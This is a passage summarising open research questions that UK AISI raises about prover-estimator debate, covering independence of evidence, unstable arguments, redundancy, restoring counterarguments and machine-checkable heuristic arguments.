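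The paper leaves open how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and suggests that the answer probably differs by subject. Two experiments from different laboratories may be independent in a way that two philosophical arguments are not. It also leaves open whether debate could settle the question, with Alice and Bob arguing over whether Alice's reasons share a source, which is all they would debate in the example of the three checks.

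Many real arguments are unstable because they have at least one point where a single mistake would invalidate the whole argument, such as the initial interpretation of a vague question. Computer scientists know how to build reliable computations out of unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and UK AISI would like a similar theorem for arguments in ordinary language. Such a theorem would also have to address independence, since redundancy only works if the parts don't all fail together. Before the first version of prover-estimator debate came out, UK AISI also called for experiments on whether small changes to people's or AI systems' answers overturn conclusions in practice, and for trials of the protocol with human participants or current AI systems.

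Another request is to bring back counterarguments. In the original form of debate, Bob could answer Alice's reasons with his own. In prover-estimator debate, he can only assign probabilities, so he can express a good objection only by lowering a probability. A debate over heuristic arguments would let him submit the objection, but this kind of debate has no counterpart to the soundness theorem.

UK AISI asks whether heuristic arguments can be made checkable by machine, even if people can't understand them, and whether assuming that some facts are uncorrelated leads to useful conclusions about training safe systems. It does not ask how heuristic arguments might be used in a debate.
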